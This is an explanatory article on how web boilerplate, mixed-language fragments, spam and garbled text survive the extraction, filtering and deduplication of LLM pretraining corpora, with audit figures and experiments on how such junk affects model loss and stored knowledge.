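# Effects of mixed-language boilerplate and page junk on what language models learn

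## What is page junk, and how does it reach a language model?

Page junk is text on a web page that has nothing to do with the page's subject, such as menus, cookie notices, adverts, spam and garbled characters. It reaches language models because most of the text they learn from comes from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in nats, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Every token normally has the same weight in that average, so a token in a cookie notice counts as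 much as one in an encyclopedia, and the model learns to predict whatever junk its developers leave in.

Linguists who build text collections from the web met this problem long before large language models existed, and they named template text boilerplate. Pomikalek (2011), in *Removing Boilerplate and Duplicate Content from Web Corpora*, gives the usual loose definition of boilerplate as uninformative material outside the main content, mostly machine-generated and repeated across pages of one site. Some cases depend on what the text is for, such as a news page's summary of another article it links to. Instructions for human annotators also differ on lists. Under the rules of CleanEval, a 2007 competition, annotators keep list items, such as a recipe's ingredients. Under the rules of the annotation tool KrdWrd, they mark lists as boilerplate unless the lists contain full sentences.

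### One page and its raw text

In an invented example, a gardening magazine's web page contains an English article of about 600 words on pruning apple trees. Above the article are a menu (Home, Articles, Shop, Contact) and a cookie notice: "We use cookies to give you the best experience on our site. By continuing to browse, you agree to our use of cookies." Halfway down, where a video should play, there is a warning from the video player's French supplier: "Vous devez installer la dernière version de Flash Player" ("You must install the latest version of Flash Player"). Flash Player is a browser plug-in that Adobe retired at the end of 2020. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar example from a real page, in which an English passage about forest fires runs straight into a French sentence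 about Flash Player.

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Most open training sets start from the public archive of one crawler, Common Crawl, which offers each page in two relevant forms. A WARC file holds the server's raw response, including the full HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out the page. A WET file holds plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from that HTML. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes this as the page's "body text", but it includes page junk. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found navigation menus, adverts and other irrelevant text in WET files, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also reports finding boilerplate and menus in them. The WET file for the gardening page would contain the menu, notice and warning as well as the article.

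The alternative is to run an extractor on the WARC file. An extractor is a program that turns HTML into text and is designed to keep only the main content. This takes more computing time and leaves much less text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared the methods on about 900,000 pages. The average page had 2,824 tokens in WET form, 1,329 with the extractor resiliparse and 1,179 with another, trafilatura. Many of the extra lines in the WET text were navigation bars, copyright statements and standard notices.

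Makers of open datasets have split over which route to take, as Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, set out:

| Dataset | Maker and year | Starting file | Extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2020 | WET | none beyond Common Crawl's own |
| RedPajama | Together, 2023 | WET | none beyond Common Crawl's own |
| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | WET | none beyond Common Crawl's own |
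| The Pile (web part) | EleutherAI, 2020 | WARC | jusText |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | WARC | trafilatura |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | WARC | trafilatura |
| DCLM | DataComp-LM collaboration, 2024 | WARC | resiliparse |
| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA, 2024 | WARC | jusText |

Accounts differ on Dolma, which Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, list under resiliparse.

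### How an extractor picks the main content

The three extractors in the table all use hand-written rules, and none of them checks whether a sentence fits the subject of the article around it.

The oldest is jusText, which Pomikalek wrote. It splits the page into blocks at HTML tags that browsers display as separate blocks, such as paragraphs, headings and list items. For each block it computes the length, the link density (how much of the text sits inside links) and the share of stop words, meaning function words such as "the" and "of". Running prose is full of stop words and menus have few. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, a reference page for the company's data-cleaning software, lists the default thresholds, and with them the rules run as follows:

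- A block with a link density above 0.2 is boilerplate.
- A block shorter than 70 characters is boilerplate if it contains any link, and undecided if it contains none.
- A longer block is boilerplate if stop words make up less than 30% of it. Above 32% it is content if it runs past 200 characters, and probable content if it does not. The narrow band between the two percentages also counts as probable content.
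- Undecided and probable blocks take their final label from their neighbours, since boilerplate tends to sit next to boilerplate and prose next to prose.

On the gardening page, the filter removes the menu immediately because each entry is only a link, and it keeps the article's paragraphs. The cookie notice has 117 characters, no link, and about half its words are stop words, so by these measures it is decent English prose and the decision depends on its position. The filter removes the notice if it sits among menu entries, but probably keeps it if it is next to the article's opening paragraph. The French warning has 57 characters and no link, which leaves it undecided, and the filter keeps it because it has article paragraphs on both sides. If the supplier had written four more words ("pour regarder cette vidéo", to watch this video), the warning would have reached 83 characters and the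 stop-word test would have applied. With an English stop-word list, the filter would have matched almost none of the warning's words and removed it.

Trafilatura relies more on the labels that web designers put in their HTML. Barbaresi (2021) explains in *Trafilatura* that the program first removes parts whose tags or attributes mark them as unwanted, such as a division of the class "nav". It then looks for parts that resemble the article, such as a section with the identifier "entry-content", and checks the pieces inside for element type, text length and link density. If the result looks faulty, it can run two other extractors, including jusText, and compare the outputs, mostly by length. As a last resort, it searches the page for text it may have missed. This process would remove the gardening menu, but it might keep the French warning if the warning is in an ordinary paragraph inside the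 article's own section. *Cleaner Pretraining Corpus Curation with Neural Web Scraping* (2024) shows trafilatura performing poorly on a page of this type, where boilerplate alternates with the body text and uses the same heading and paragraph tags.

Resiliparse is designed primarily for speed. Its rules match tags and simple text patterns to remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some adverts and any invisible elements it can detect without drawing the page. Resiliparse's manual page, *HTML2Text*, includes a toy example in which plain conversion prints the menu entries and copyright line along with the article, and turning on main-content extraction removes both. The toy page also has a message for browsers without JavaScript, inside a "noscript" tag, which the program skips unless the user asks for it. A plug-in warning would therefore be removed by default if it were in that tag, but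 not if it were in a normal paragraph.

The programs therefore differ in how much they let through. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of web extraction, resiliparse captured somewhat more of the wanted text than trafilatura but admitted over three times as much boilerplate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an account of building an Arabic model, shows one page in three versions. The WET text includes material from outside the article, resiliparse leaves in some navigation labels and counters, and trafilatura gives the cleanest result. This example covers only one page, but it agrees with the larger comparisons. Strict filtering can also remove useful content; Li and colleagues observed that jusText generally deletes tables. Ma and colleagues replace the rules with a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters that labels every block "main" or "other". This model can in principle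 use the meaning of a sentence, but the large datasets in the table predate it.

### Language labels, filters and duplicates

Suppose the extractor has removed the menu and kept the article, the French warning, the cookie notice and a small counter reading "3 likes". The remaining steps vary between datasets, but RefinedWeb is a good guide because Penedo and colleagues describe each step in order. A gardening magazine passes the filter they applied before extraction, which discarded pages by address alone, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address.

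The next step is language identification. A small classifier uses short runs of characters to score the document against 176 languages. Penedo and colleagues drop any document whose best score is below 0.65, which usually means the page has no natural text. For an English dataset, they also drop every document whose best match is another language. The gardening page has about 3,500 characters, of which 57 are French. The classifier labels the whole page English, so the French warning passes this step along with the rest of the text.

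Shao and colleagues use a finer method to find mixed-language documents. They label the language of each sentence separately, then add up the labels, weighted by sentence length, to get the shares p and q of the two languages in the document. From these they compute the entropy, H = −(p log p + q log q), which is zero for a document in one language and largest for an even split. They treat any document scoring above 0.1 as a candidate. With natural logarithms and perfect sentence labels, that threshold corresponds to roughly 2% of the text being in the second language. The gardening page, at 1.6%, scores about 0.08, so even a search designed for mixed documents would miss it.

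Penedo and colleagues then filter out documents in which lines, paragraphs or word sequences repeat too often, followed by documents with an abnormal length, too many symbols per word or other signs that they are not natural language. These rules target machine-made spam, and a 600-word article on apple trees passes them. A separate filter deletes single lines that are social-media counters, navigation buttons or calls to action, and removes the whole document if the deletions come to more than 5% of it. This filter deletes the "3 likes" counter but keeps the French sentence, which matches none of the listed types of line.

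Some pipelines add a learned quality filter, a classifier that scores each document and keeps the best. Penedo and colleagues avoided one for fear of adding biases, whereas DCLM depends on it. The classifier scores the document as a whole, so when a good article passes, its junk stays in. The score also depends on the extracted text, so the choice of extractor affects which pages are kept as well as how clean they are. Li and colleagues extracted the same pages with three different extractors and ran the results through DCLM's filters. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one.

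Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, catches long runs of template text, such as a licence or a disclaimer, but it can miss a short notice that appears on a million pages. RefinedWeb deduplicates in two passes. The first uses a technique named MinHash, which reduces each document to a set of numerical fingerprints taken from its overlapping five-token sequences, and uses them to estimate how much two documents overlap. This pass removes pages that are near-copies of one another. The gardening article is unique, so it stays. The second pass looks for exact matches inside documents and cuts any passage of more than 50 consecutive tokens that occurs elsewhere. The cookie notice has 23 words and the French warning has nine, so both fall well short of 50 tokens. The text around them is unique, so they don't form part of a longer match, and the second pass leaves them in.

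The last step is packing. Models process text in sequences of fixed length (2,048 tokens in the models of Shao and colleagues), but web pages vary in length, so developers commonly join documents end to end with a marker between them and cut the result into equal pieces. Packing removes none of the text, so the model is trained on a paragraph about cutting back the leading shoot, then nine words of French about a plug-in, then more about apple trees. Each token shifts its parameters slightly towards predicting text in that order.

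### Kinds of junk

Junk can fill a whole document or sit inside a good one. Most of the tests above, including the language label, the spam rules and MinHash, accept or reject entire documents, so they suit documents that are entirely junk. Only the extractor, the line filter and the search for long exact repeats target junk inside a good document. Discarding the whole document to remove that junk would also discard the article.

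Template text is the typical junk inside a good document. Ma and colleagues point out that most sites produce their pages from shared templates, and they sort Common Crawl's 300 billion HTML pages into about 1.2 billion groups of similar structure, averaging some 250 pages each. The same few phrases therefore recur very often. Pomikalek warned that this inflates the counts of words such as "home", "search" and "print" and so misrepresents the language. Comparing many pages from one site can expose its template, but this requires enough pages and fails when the menus vary. All three extractors in the table instead judge each page on its own.

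Off-topic text interleaved with an article, such as a teaser for another story, an advert between two paragraphs or an unrelated comment, may not repeat at all. It is often fluent prose in the right language, so rules about links and stop words are little help in detecting it. It can be recognised by the break in subject.

Spam usually fills the whole document. Penedo and colleagues describe pages made mostly of keyword lists, boilerplate or strings of special characters, and placeholder text written for search engines and copied across many sites. Pomikalek left spam out of jusText, arguing that it needs a fundamentally different approach from boilerplate. A spam page can have clean HTML and main content that is itself junk.

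Garbled text can make up part of a page or all of it. Some is already on the page, and some is introduced during processing. On Common Crawl's forum, Sebastian, in *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, acknowledges problems in detecting a page's character encoding, the code that maps stored bytes to letters. A wrong guess turns accented letters, or an entire page in a non-Latin script, into nonsense. Ma and colleagues report that extractors also reduce formulas to raw typesetting commands and flatten tables into loose strings of words.

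Fragments in another language overlap with several of these kinds of junk, but not all mixed-language text is junk. Shao and colleagues sort documents with two languages into three classes. Parallel documents give the same content in both languages, such as an Airbnb listing with its translation. Code-switching documents have different but related content in each language, and include both forum threads where people change language and English articles that quote a foreign phrase. In the remaining documents, labelled miscellaneous, the content in the two languages is unrelated, mainly because multilingual boilerplate, foreign adverts or navigation elements are attached to a page in one language, as with the plug-in warning on the gardening page.

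## How much page junk and wrong-language text survives cleaning?

In cleaned corpora for widely used languages, nearly every document is in the right language, and perhaps one in ten is mostly junk. In the corpora for some small languages, most documents are in the wrong language. These figures come from audits, in which people read and label a random sample of the finished corpus. A sample of a few hundred documents gives only a rough percentage, and the result depends heavily on what the readers count as junk.

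### Reading samples by hand

The first large audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), predates most of today's training sets. Its 51 volunteers checked 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair within one of five public datasets. For each corpus, a volunteer read about 100 random lines and marked each as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the three datasets made up of translated sentence pairs, volunteers could also mark a translation as wrong. Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines.

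The other two datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain the kind of ordinary web text used in pretraining. On average, 87% of OSCAR's lines and 72% of mC4's were correct, with every audited language weighted equally. These percentages are a poor measure of page junk, because Kreutzer and colleagues counted boilerplate as correct if it was in the right language. They also concentrated on the smallest languages and asked the volunteers to be forgiving, so the percentages don't describe either dataset as a whole.

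A European research project, High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), has since inspected its own corpora twice. It collects text in almost 200 languages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, and extracts it with trafilatura. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the inspection of 22 languages in the second release. Native or fluent speakers read 200 documents per language (600 for Russian) and judged whether most of each document's text was in the right language, whether most of it looked unnatural, and whether it was pornographic.

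For most languages, 0 to 3% of documents were pornographic and 0 to 3% were in the wrong language. The exceptions for wrong-language text were Asturian, a relative of Spanish, at 31%, Scottish Gaelic at 11%, and Nynorsk, the less common written form of Norwegian, at 7%. Unnatural text was more common, averaging about 10% of documents. This label covered keyword lists for search engines, ungrammatical adverts and pages consisting mostly of menus or boilerplate. The rate was 2% for German, 13% for English and 25% for both Chinese and Iranian Persian. Pages that Common Crawl collected between 2017 and 2020 were about half as likely to be unnatural as its older pages or those from the Internet Archive. Burchell and colleagues think this is probably because Common Crawl changed how it ranks sites for crawling in 2017, which helped it avoid spam.

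A good article with a cookie notice in the middle would pass this inspection, since the questions are about most of the text. The readers also saw at most 1,000 characters of a long document, 500 from its beginning and 500 from the start of its second half, so they would rarely have seen a footer. Embedded boilerplate did survive the cleaning. When Burchell and colleagues listed the most frequent word sequences in each language, most lists included phrases such as "read more", "edit source" and "view map", usually from Wikipedia and the blogging site Blogspot.

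*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports an inspection of the third release that came closer to measuring page junk. Speakers of 23 languages marked any document containing "artifacts", meaning navigation elements, headings or list items run together, truncated text and similar faults. They inspected 348 documents per language on average. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the percentage of documents marked in eight of the languages.

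| Language | Contains artifacts | Unnatural | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0–3 | 5–13 | 0–1 |
| Chinese | 0–5 | 2–8 | 0–2 |
| French | 13–23 | 10–21 | 0–1 |
| English | 29–43 | 0–5 | 0–1 |
| Japanese | 47–61 | 13–23 | 0–1 |
| Yoruba | 7–16 | 0–5 | 4–11 |
| Asturian | 2–9 | 2–8 | 19–31 |
| Bosnian | 52–62 | 3–8 | 66–75 |

The readers probably applied different standards, since it seems unlikely that one pipeline would leave artifacts in a third of English documents and almost no German ones. Oepen and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions were fuzzy, and mention two readers of Czech, one of whom marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other 1%. The confidence intervals account for sample size but not for such disagreement. The artifact column is therefore good evidence that page junk is common even in a carefully cleaned corpus, but it isn't a reliable measure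 of how common. The language column is more reliable, although Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that many sentences belong to both.

### Junk that passes the filters

Reading a few hundred documents shows roughly how common a problem is, but rarely where it comes from. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tried to trace the sources of problems in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2, a set of corpora that Hugging Face built by applying one recipe to more than a thousand languages.

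Their auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, with tools for counting, searching and sampling the corpus. It could read at most 300 documents per run. When it noticed a suspicious pattern, it wrote a rule to select the affected documents, such as a condition on the web address. Applying the rule to the whole corpus gave an exact count. A native speaker labelled a sample of the selected documents, mixed with others, with no indication of which rule had selected them. Three runs, costing between $2.21 and $2.84 each, produced seven different rules, and the speaker's labels supported six.

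The largest problem was a machine-generated content farm spread over thousands of free web addresses. It made up 5.3% of the corpus's documents (1.4 million) but 12.3% of its words, because its pages were unusually long. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective. In one crawl from early 2023, 38.7% of the Slovak documents came from the farm.

FineWeb2's filters could not distinguish these pages from good ones. The pages had an average language score of 0.98 out of 1, and none belonged to a large group of near-duplicates. Šuppa and colleagues calculated the effect of requiring a higher language score, fewer near-duplicates and agreement among three further language identifiers. These stricter rules would keep 87% of the farm's pages but only 52% of the other documents, increasing the farm's share of the corpus.

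The other supported rules found adult spam (0.2 to 0.4% of documents, depending on the rule) and pages in Czech or a mixture of Czech and Slovak (0.12 to 0.17%). Some of the mixed pages came from online shops that had pasted in Czech product descriptions from a shared catalogue. Spam can also end up in a model's list of tokens. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) recounts researchers' finding that many of GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens were phrases associated with pornography, gambling or scams.

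These percentages cover only patterns the model happened to detect. The speaker also labelled 25 documents drawn at random from the whole corpus and judged two (8%) defective, but with so few documents the true rate could be as high as 25%. The speaker did not count noisy but usable pages as defective, so this figure also leaves out junk inside usable pages. A separate run with a stronger model found advertising boilerplate spliced into the text of 18,887 articles, about 0.07% of the corpus, but nobody has checked the detection rule against human labels.

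These problems could be found without letting the agent explore freely. When Šuppa and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 5 only the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, it proposed four rules that held up, more than in any exploratory run. The agent was mainly useful for measuring each problem over the whole corpus and checking its own rules as it went.

### How accurate is language identification on web text?

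Every multilingual corpus relies on a language identifier, and developers have usually tested these programs on clean sentences. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on web text. More than eighty annotators, mostly language-technology researchers, helped label 373,230 lines in 109 languages.

The scores are F1 scores, averaged with each language counting equally. F1 is the harmonic mean, here on a scale to 100, of precision (the share of lines given a language's label that are in that language) and recall (the share of lines in the language that receive its label). GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2, scored 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. OpenLID, which HPLT uses, fell from 90.4 to 68.0. CLD2, an older Google program, scored highest on the web lines at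 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the 109 languages.

Part of the drop may come from the two tests covering different languages. The test by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues may also be biased in the programs' favour. They used existing identifiers to find text for the annotators, because nobody could search the raw web for a rare language by hand. The test therefore omits text that no identifier recognises.

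Boilerplate also caused trouble for the annotators. All 16 lines that received four or more different labels were boilerplate. "Post a Comment", for example, was labelled Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili and English. This probably happened because annotators selected whole pages in their own language, including the English template text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found so many English lines under other languages that they ran an extra program to remove them.

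Closely related languages are hard to separate even without template text. Šuppa and colleagues tested three language identifiers on CHALIS, a benchmark of deliberately difficult sentences. Of 36 sentences that were certainly Slovak, fastText recognised 22% and the other two identifiers about two-thirds each. More than half of the benchmark's Czech and Slovak text was equally valid in both languages, so no single label could be right. Combining the identifiers worked much better on sentences with one correct answer. When all three labelled a sentence as Czech, they were right 256 times out of 257.

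### Why small languages fare worse

If a language identifier mislabels even a small share of the documents in a large language, they can make up much of a small language's corpus. HPLT 3.0 contains 725 million Spanish documents. Suppose the identifier mistakes one in 10,000 of them for Asturian, and the Asturian corpus has 200,000 genuine documents. The 72,500 mislabeled Spanish documents would then make up 27% of the Asturian corpus. By contrast, even if the identifier mistook one Asturian document in ten for Spanish, those 20,000 documents would make up only 0.003% of the Spanish corpus. The error rates and the number of Asturian documents are invented, but the 27% falls within the 19 to 31% that Oepen and colleagues measured.

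Kreutzer and colleagues found that 16% of lines in mC4 were in the wrong language when every audited language counted equally, but only 2.3% when they weighted each language by its size. For OSCAR, the figures were 6.3% and 0.5%. An overall error rate for a multilingual dataset therefore mostly reflects its largest languages.

Cleaning tools also do less for small languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that for many of these languages, most of the text available for training a language identifier is religious, which is poor training for recognizing text from shops and forums. FineWeb2 has a word-list filter against closely related languages, but uses it only where measured contamination was above 10%. Slovak was below that threshold, so the filter was not applied to it.

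Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, shows how little usable text can be left. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, report an audit in which a native speaker read 100 random examples from each of a range of corpora. Four large collections gave these results, in percent of examples:

| Collection | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language, wrong translation or not language |
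|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 12 | 1 | 87 |
| CulturaX | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| NLLB (English–Lombard pairs) | 1 | 0 | 99 |

The causes differ between datasets. Most of the bad examples in HPLT 3.0 were in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese, so better language identification would help. The CulturaX sample had no wrong-language text, but almost all of it was Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations that bots had written from templates. The annotator accepted the first copy of each template and marked the rest as boilerplate. NLLB nominally has 8.7 million sentence pairs for Lombard, and a developer who looked only at that number would think the language had plenty of data.

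Some developers now make up for the shortage with machine translation, which can introduce stray text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens that NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat made by translating English documents into 22 Indian languages. In an early sample, an automatic check found characters from an unexpected script in 41% of Odia documents, 30% of Kannada and 19% of Punjabi, compared with 0.4% of Hindi.

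The developers caution that a flag does not necessarily mean an error, since a good translation may keep computer code, web addresses or other material in the original script. The sample also dates from before they rewrote or rejected poor translations, and they did not measure how many script errors remained afterwards, so the percentages cannot establish how common these errors are in the released corpus. Some of the stray text was clearly wrong, though. A later review of low-quality translations found Korean words in Kannada documents, and many of the problems came from one set of ordinary English web pages.

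### Finding two languages in one document

Nearly all of these language figures give each document or line a single label, so they miss small fragments such as the French warning on the gardening page. If every page in an English corpus ended with a French footer making up 2% of its text, an audit of whole documents would find none in the wrong language, even though 2% of the training text would be French. A stricter confidence threshold would not help much, because each page is almost entirely English and would still get a high score as English.

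The language of a short line is hard to identify, so labelling text line by line can overstate how much of it is foreign. HPLT labels each segment of a document (roughly a line) as well as the whole, and in HPLT 3.0 an average of 71.5% of segments match their document's language. Oepen and colleagues note that the match is usually worst for small languages and those with a larger, similar neighbour, which suggests that many of the mismatches are labelling mistakes.

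Shao and colleagues dealt with this in two stages, using a cheap calculation to find candidates and a language model to check them. The first stage is the entropy score from the gardening example, and a document becomes a candidate if it scores above 0.1. The language shares behind the score come from fastText, which gives each sentence *i* a confidence *p* for English and for one other language. Each share is the average confidence over the document, with longer sentences (length *l*) counting for more:

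P(language) = Σ *l*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(language) / Σ *l*ᵢ

Shao and colleagues rescale the two shares to add up to 1 before they compute the entropy, H.

If fastText labels every sentence with full confidence, a page with 4,900 characters of English and a 100-character French footer has P = 0.98 for English and 0.02 for French. In nats, H = −(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02) = 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098. This is just below the threshold, so the page does not become a candidate. With only 1,000 characters of English, the same footer makes up 9% of the page, H rises to 0.30 and the page becomes a candidate. The method therefore misses template text mainly on long pages, where it is a small share of the text.

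Shao and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm. With base 2 instead of base e, the cutoff would drop to about 1.3% of the text, low enough to catch the plug-in warning on the gardening page.

The calculation also picks up pages in only one language. If fastText gives French an average probability of 3% across an English page, H comes to 0.13 and the page becomes a candidate even if it contains no French. In the second stage, Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, therefore checks whether each candidate really contains two languages. If it does, the model classifies it as parallel, code-switching or miscellaneous.

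Shao and colleagues applied this to 240 billion tokens, split equally among English, German, Spanish and French. The English text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and the rest came from FineWeb2. About 5% of the corpus passed the first stage, and about 2% passed the second. The last column of the table multiplies the miscellaneous share by the bilingual share.

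| Language pair | Bilingual, share of corpus | Parallel | Code-switching | Miscellaneous | Miscellaneous, share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.80% | 10% | 75% | 15% | 0.42% |
| English–Spanish | 1.62% | 17% | 69% | 14% | 0.23% |
| English–French | 2.40% | 15% | 73% | 12% | 0.29% |
| Overall | about 2% | 14% | 72% | 14% | about 0.3% |

Most bilingual documents are not junk. In the English–French data, many of the parallel documents were thesis records with abstracts in both languages, dictionary entries and travel listings. Much of the code-switching came from Pinterest, forums and shop reviews. Some of this material is valuable. When Shao and colleagues removed all the bilingual documents, their models' translation scores fell by more than half. Unrelated fragments, such as foreign boilerplate and adverts, make up only about 0.3% of the corpus.

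That figure counts whole documents, and the foreign text is usually a small part of each, so the share of stray foreign tokens is probably well below 0.3%. But the search misses most fragments that make up less than about 2% of a page, and it covers only language pairs that include English, so a German advert on a French page does not count. The corpora had also already been extracted and filtered, and raw web text would contain more. The method can detect only junk in a second language. An English cookie notice in an English article adds nothing to the entropy, so the 0.3% excludes the most common kind of page junk.

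## How can junk text change what a model learns?

Junk in the training text can harm a language model in four ways. It takes up training steps that could have gone to useful text, and parameters that could have stored useful facts. It also sits among the words the model uses to predict useful text, and in extreme cases it makes training break down. In one experiment with random noise, about four-fifths of the harm came from the noise displacing useful text. Any further harm from junk depends largely on how easily the model can tell it from useful text.

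### What junk would cost an ideal model

Suppose that a share *a* of the documents in a training set are junk and the rest are clean. Let C(x) be the probability of a document x among clean documents, and J(x) its probability among junk documents. A model that has learned the training set perfectly gives the document the probability

M(x) = (1 − *a*) C(x) + *a* J(x).

The junk term cannot be negative, so M(x) is at least (1 − *a*) C(x). Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into losses for the whole document:

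−ln M(x) ≤ −ln C(x) + ln(1/(1 − *a*)).

The term −ln C(x) is the loss of a perfect model of the clean documents alone. Junk therefore adds at most ln(1/(1 − *a*)) nats to the loss on a clean document, whatever its length. If a fifth of the documents are junk, the limit is 0.22 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Even if seven-eighths are junk, the limit is 2.1 nats.

Junk in the training data makes a model's predictions only slightly worse, because the model has to identify each document's type just once. Before the first word of an article on apple trees, it must assign a fifth of its probability to junk. After a few words about pruning, junk is very unlikely, and the predictions are almost identical to those of a model trained on clean text.

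Junk in the middle of an article raises a model's loss more than separate junk documents do, because it can begin anywhere. If the chance of an interruption is *s* at every token, the model has to assign that much probability to an interruption each time, which adds ln(1/(1 − *s*)) nats per token to its loss on the article. With an average of one interruption per 200 tokens, the increase is 0.005 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 5 nats, compared with 0.22 for separate junk documents. Even so, the increase is less than 0.2% for a model with an average loss of 3 nats per token.

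These figures are for an idealised model that has enough parameters to represent both clean text and junk exactly, and has seen enough of both to learn them. Real models have too few parameters and see too little text to do this, so junk can harm them much more.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for single tokens in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. If clean text and noise never begin in the same way, adding noise to the training set does not change the best prediction after any stretch of clean text. They suggest that this helps explain why one model can learn several languages, since an English document and a French one differ from the start. The result does not cover the French plug-in warning on the gardening page, because that warning follows English words.

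### Training steps lost to noise

Ru and colleagues also measured the effect of noise on real models by training versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a corpus of about 8 billion tokens. They added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. To imitate garbled pages they had found on the web, they made about 100 of the tokens more frequent than the rest. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. A model with 774 million parameters reached a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

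These increases are small but much larger than the ideal calculation predicts. At a loss of about 3 nats per token, a 1% increase is 0.03 nats, over a hundred times the 0.0002 nats calculated above. This is partly because every model was trained for the same number of steps, so the model with 20% noise was trained on a fifth less clean text. When Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text, the gap narrowed.

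A second set of experiments lets us estimate how much of the harm comes from lost training. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained 160-million-parameter models on C4 and replaced some of the training sequences with random tokens. The table shows the average loss on clean text over three runs.

| Sequences replaced by noise | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
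|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

A model trained for 20,000 steps with 50% noise has trained on as much clean text as one trained for 10,000 steps without noise. Their losses are 3.656 and 3.627 nats per token, so the noise raises the loss by 0.029 nats when the amount of clean text is equal. The noisy model's loss is 0.150 nats higher than that of a model trained for 20,000 steps without noise. The smaller amount of clean text therefore accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.15 nats, or four-fifths. This split is approximate because the two runs with equal clean text also differ in their learning-rate schedules and in how much clean text each step contained.

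Average loss can hide larger changes in particular abilities. Guo and colleagues also used LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage from its broader context. They report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. For the small model, 10% noise made no difference, but 50% noise raised perplexity from 405 to 797. This is a loss increase of 0.68 nats, compared with 0.19 nats on ordinary C4 text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 15% noise raised perplexity from 114 to 160. Scores changed less on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing would give 50%. The small model's accuracy fell from 60.5% without noise to 58.5% with 50% noise.

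Ru and colleagues argue more strongly that loss doesn't reliably predict later performance, but their evidence is thin. They trained linear classifiers on their finished models for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the three noisy ones. Another model, trained with 5% noise drawn mostly from a narrow range of the vocabulary, had lower loss on clean text than the model with 5% uniform noise, yet its accuracy was only 69.8%. But this drop disappeared when they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, and they trained only one model for each type of noise.

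### Facts crowded out by junk

Junk can do much more damage to a model's knowledge of facts when it looks like the useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, in randomly chosen sentence patterns. Because almost all the facts were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how many bits of information a model stored. Without junk, their models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

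They then made useful biographies one-eighth of the training tokens and junk biographies the other seven-eighths. They trained for eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The random junk described 100 million people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The repetitive junk described only 1,000 people, over and over. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography.

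| Junk | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | as little as one-twentieth |
| Random | 300 | one-third |
| Random | 600 | two-thirds |
| Random | 1,000 | about three-quarters |
| Repetitive | 100 | unchanged |
| Random, useful text marked | 100 | half |
| Random, useful text marked | 300 | unchanged |

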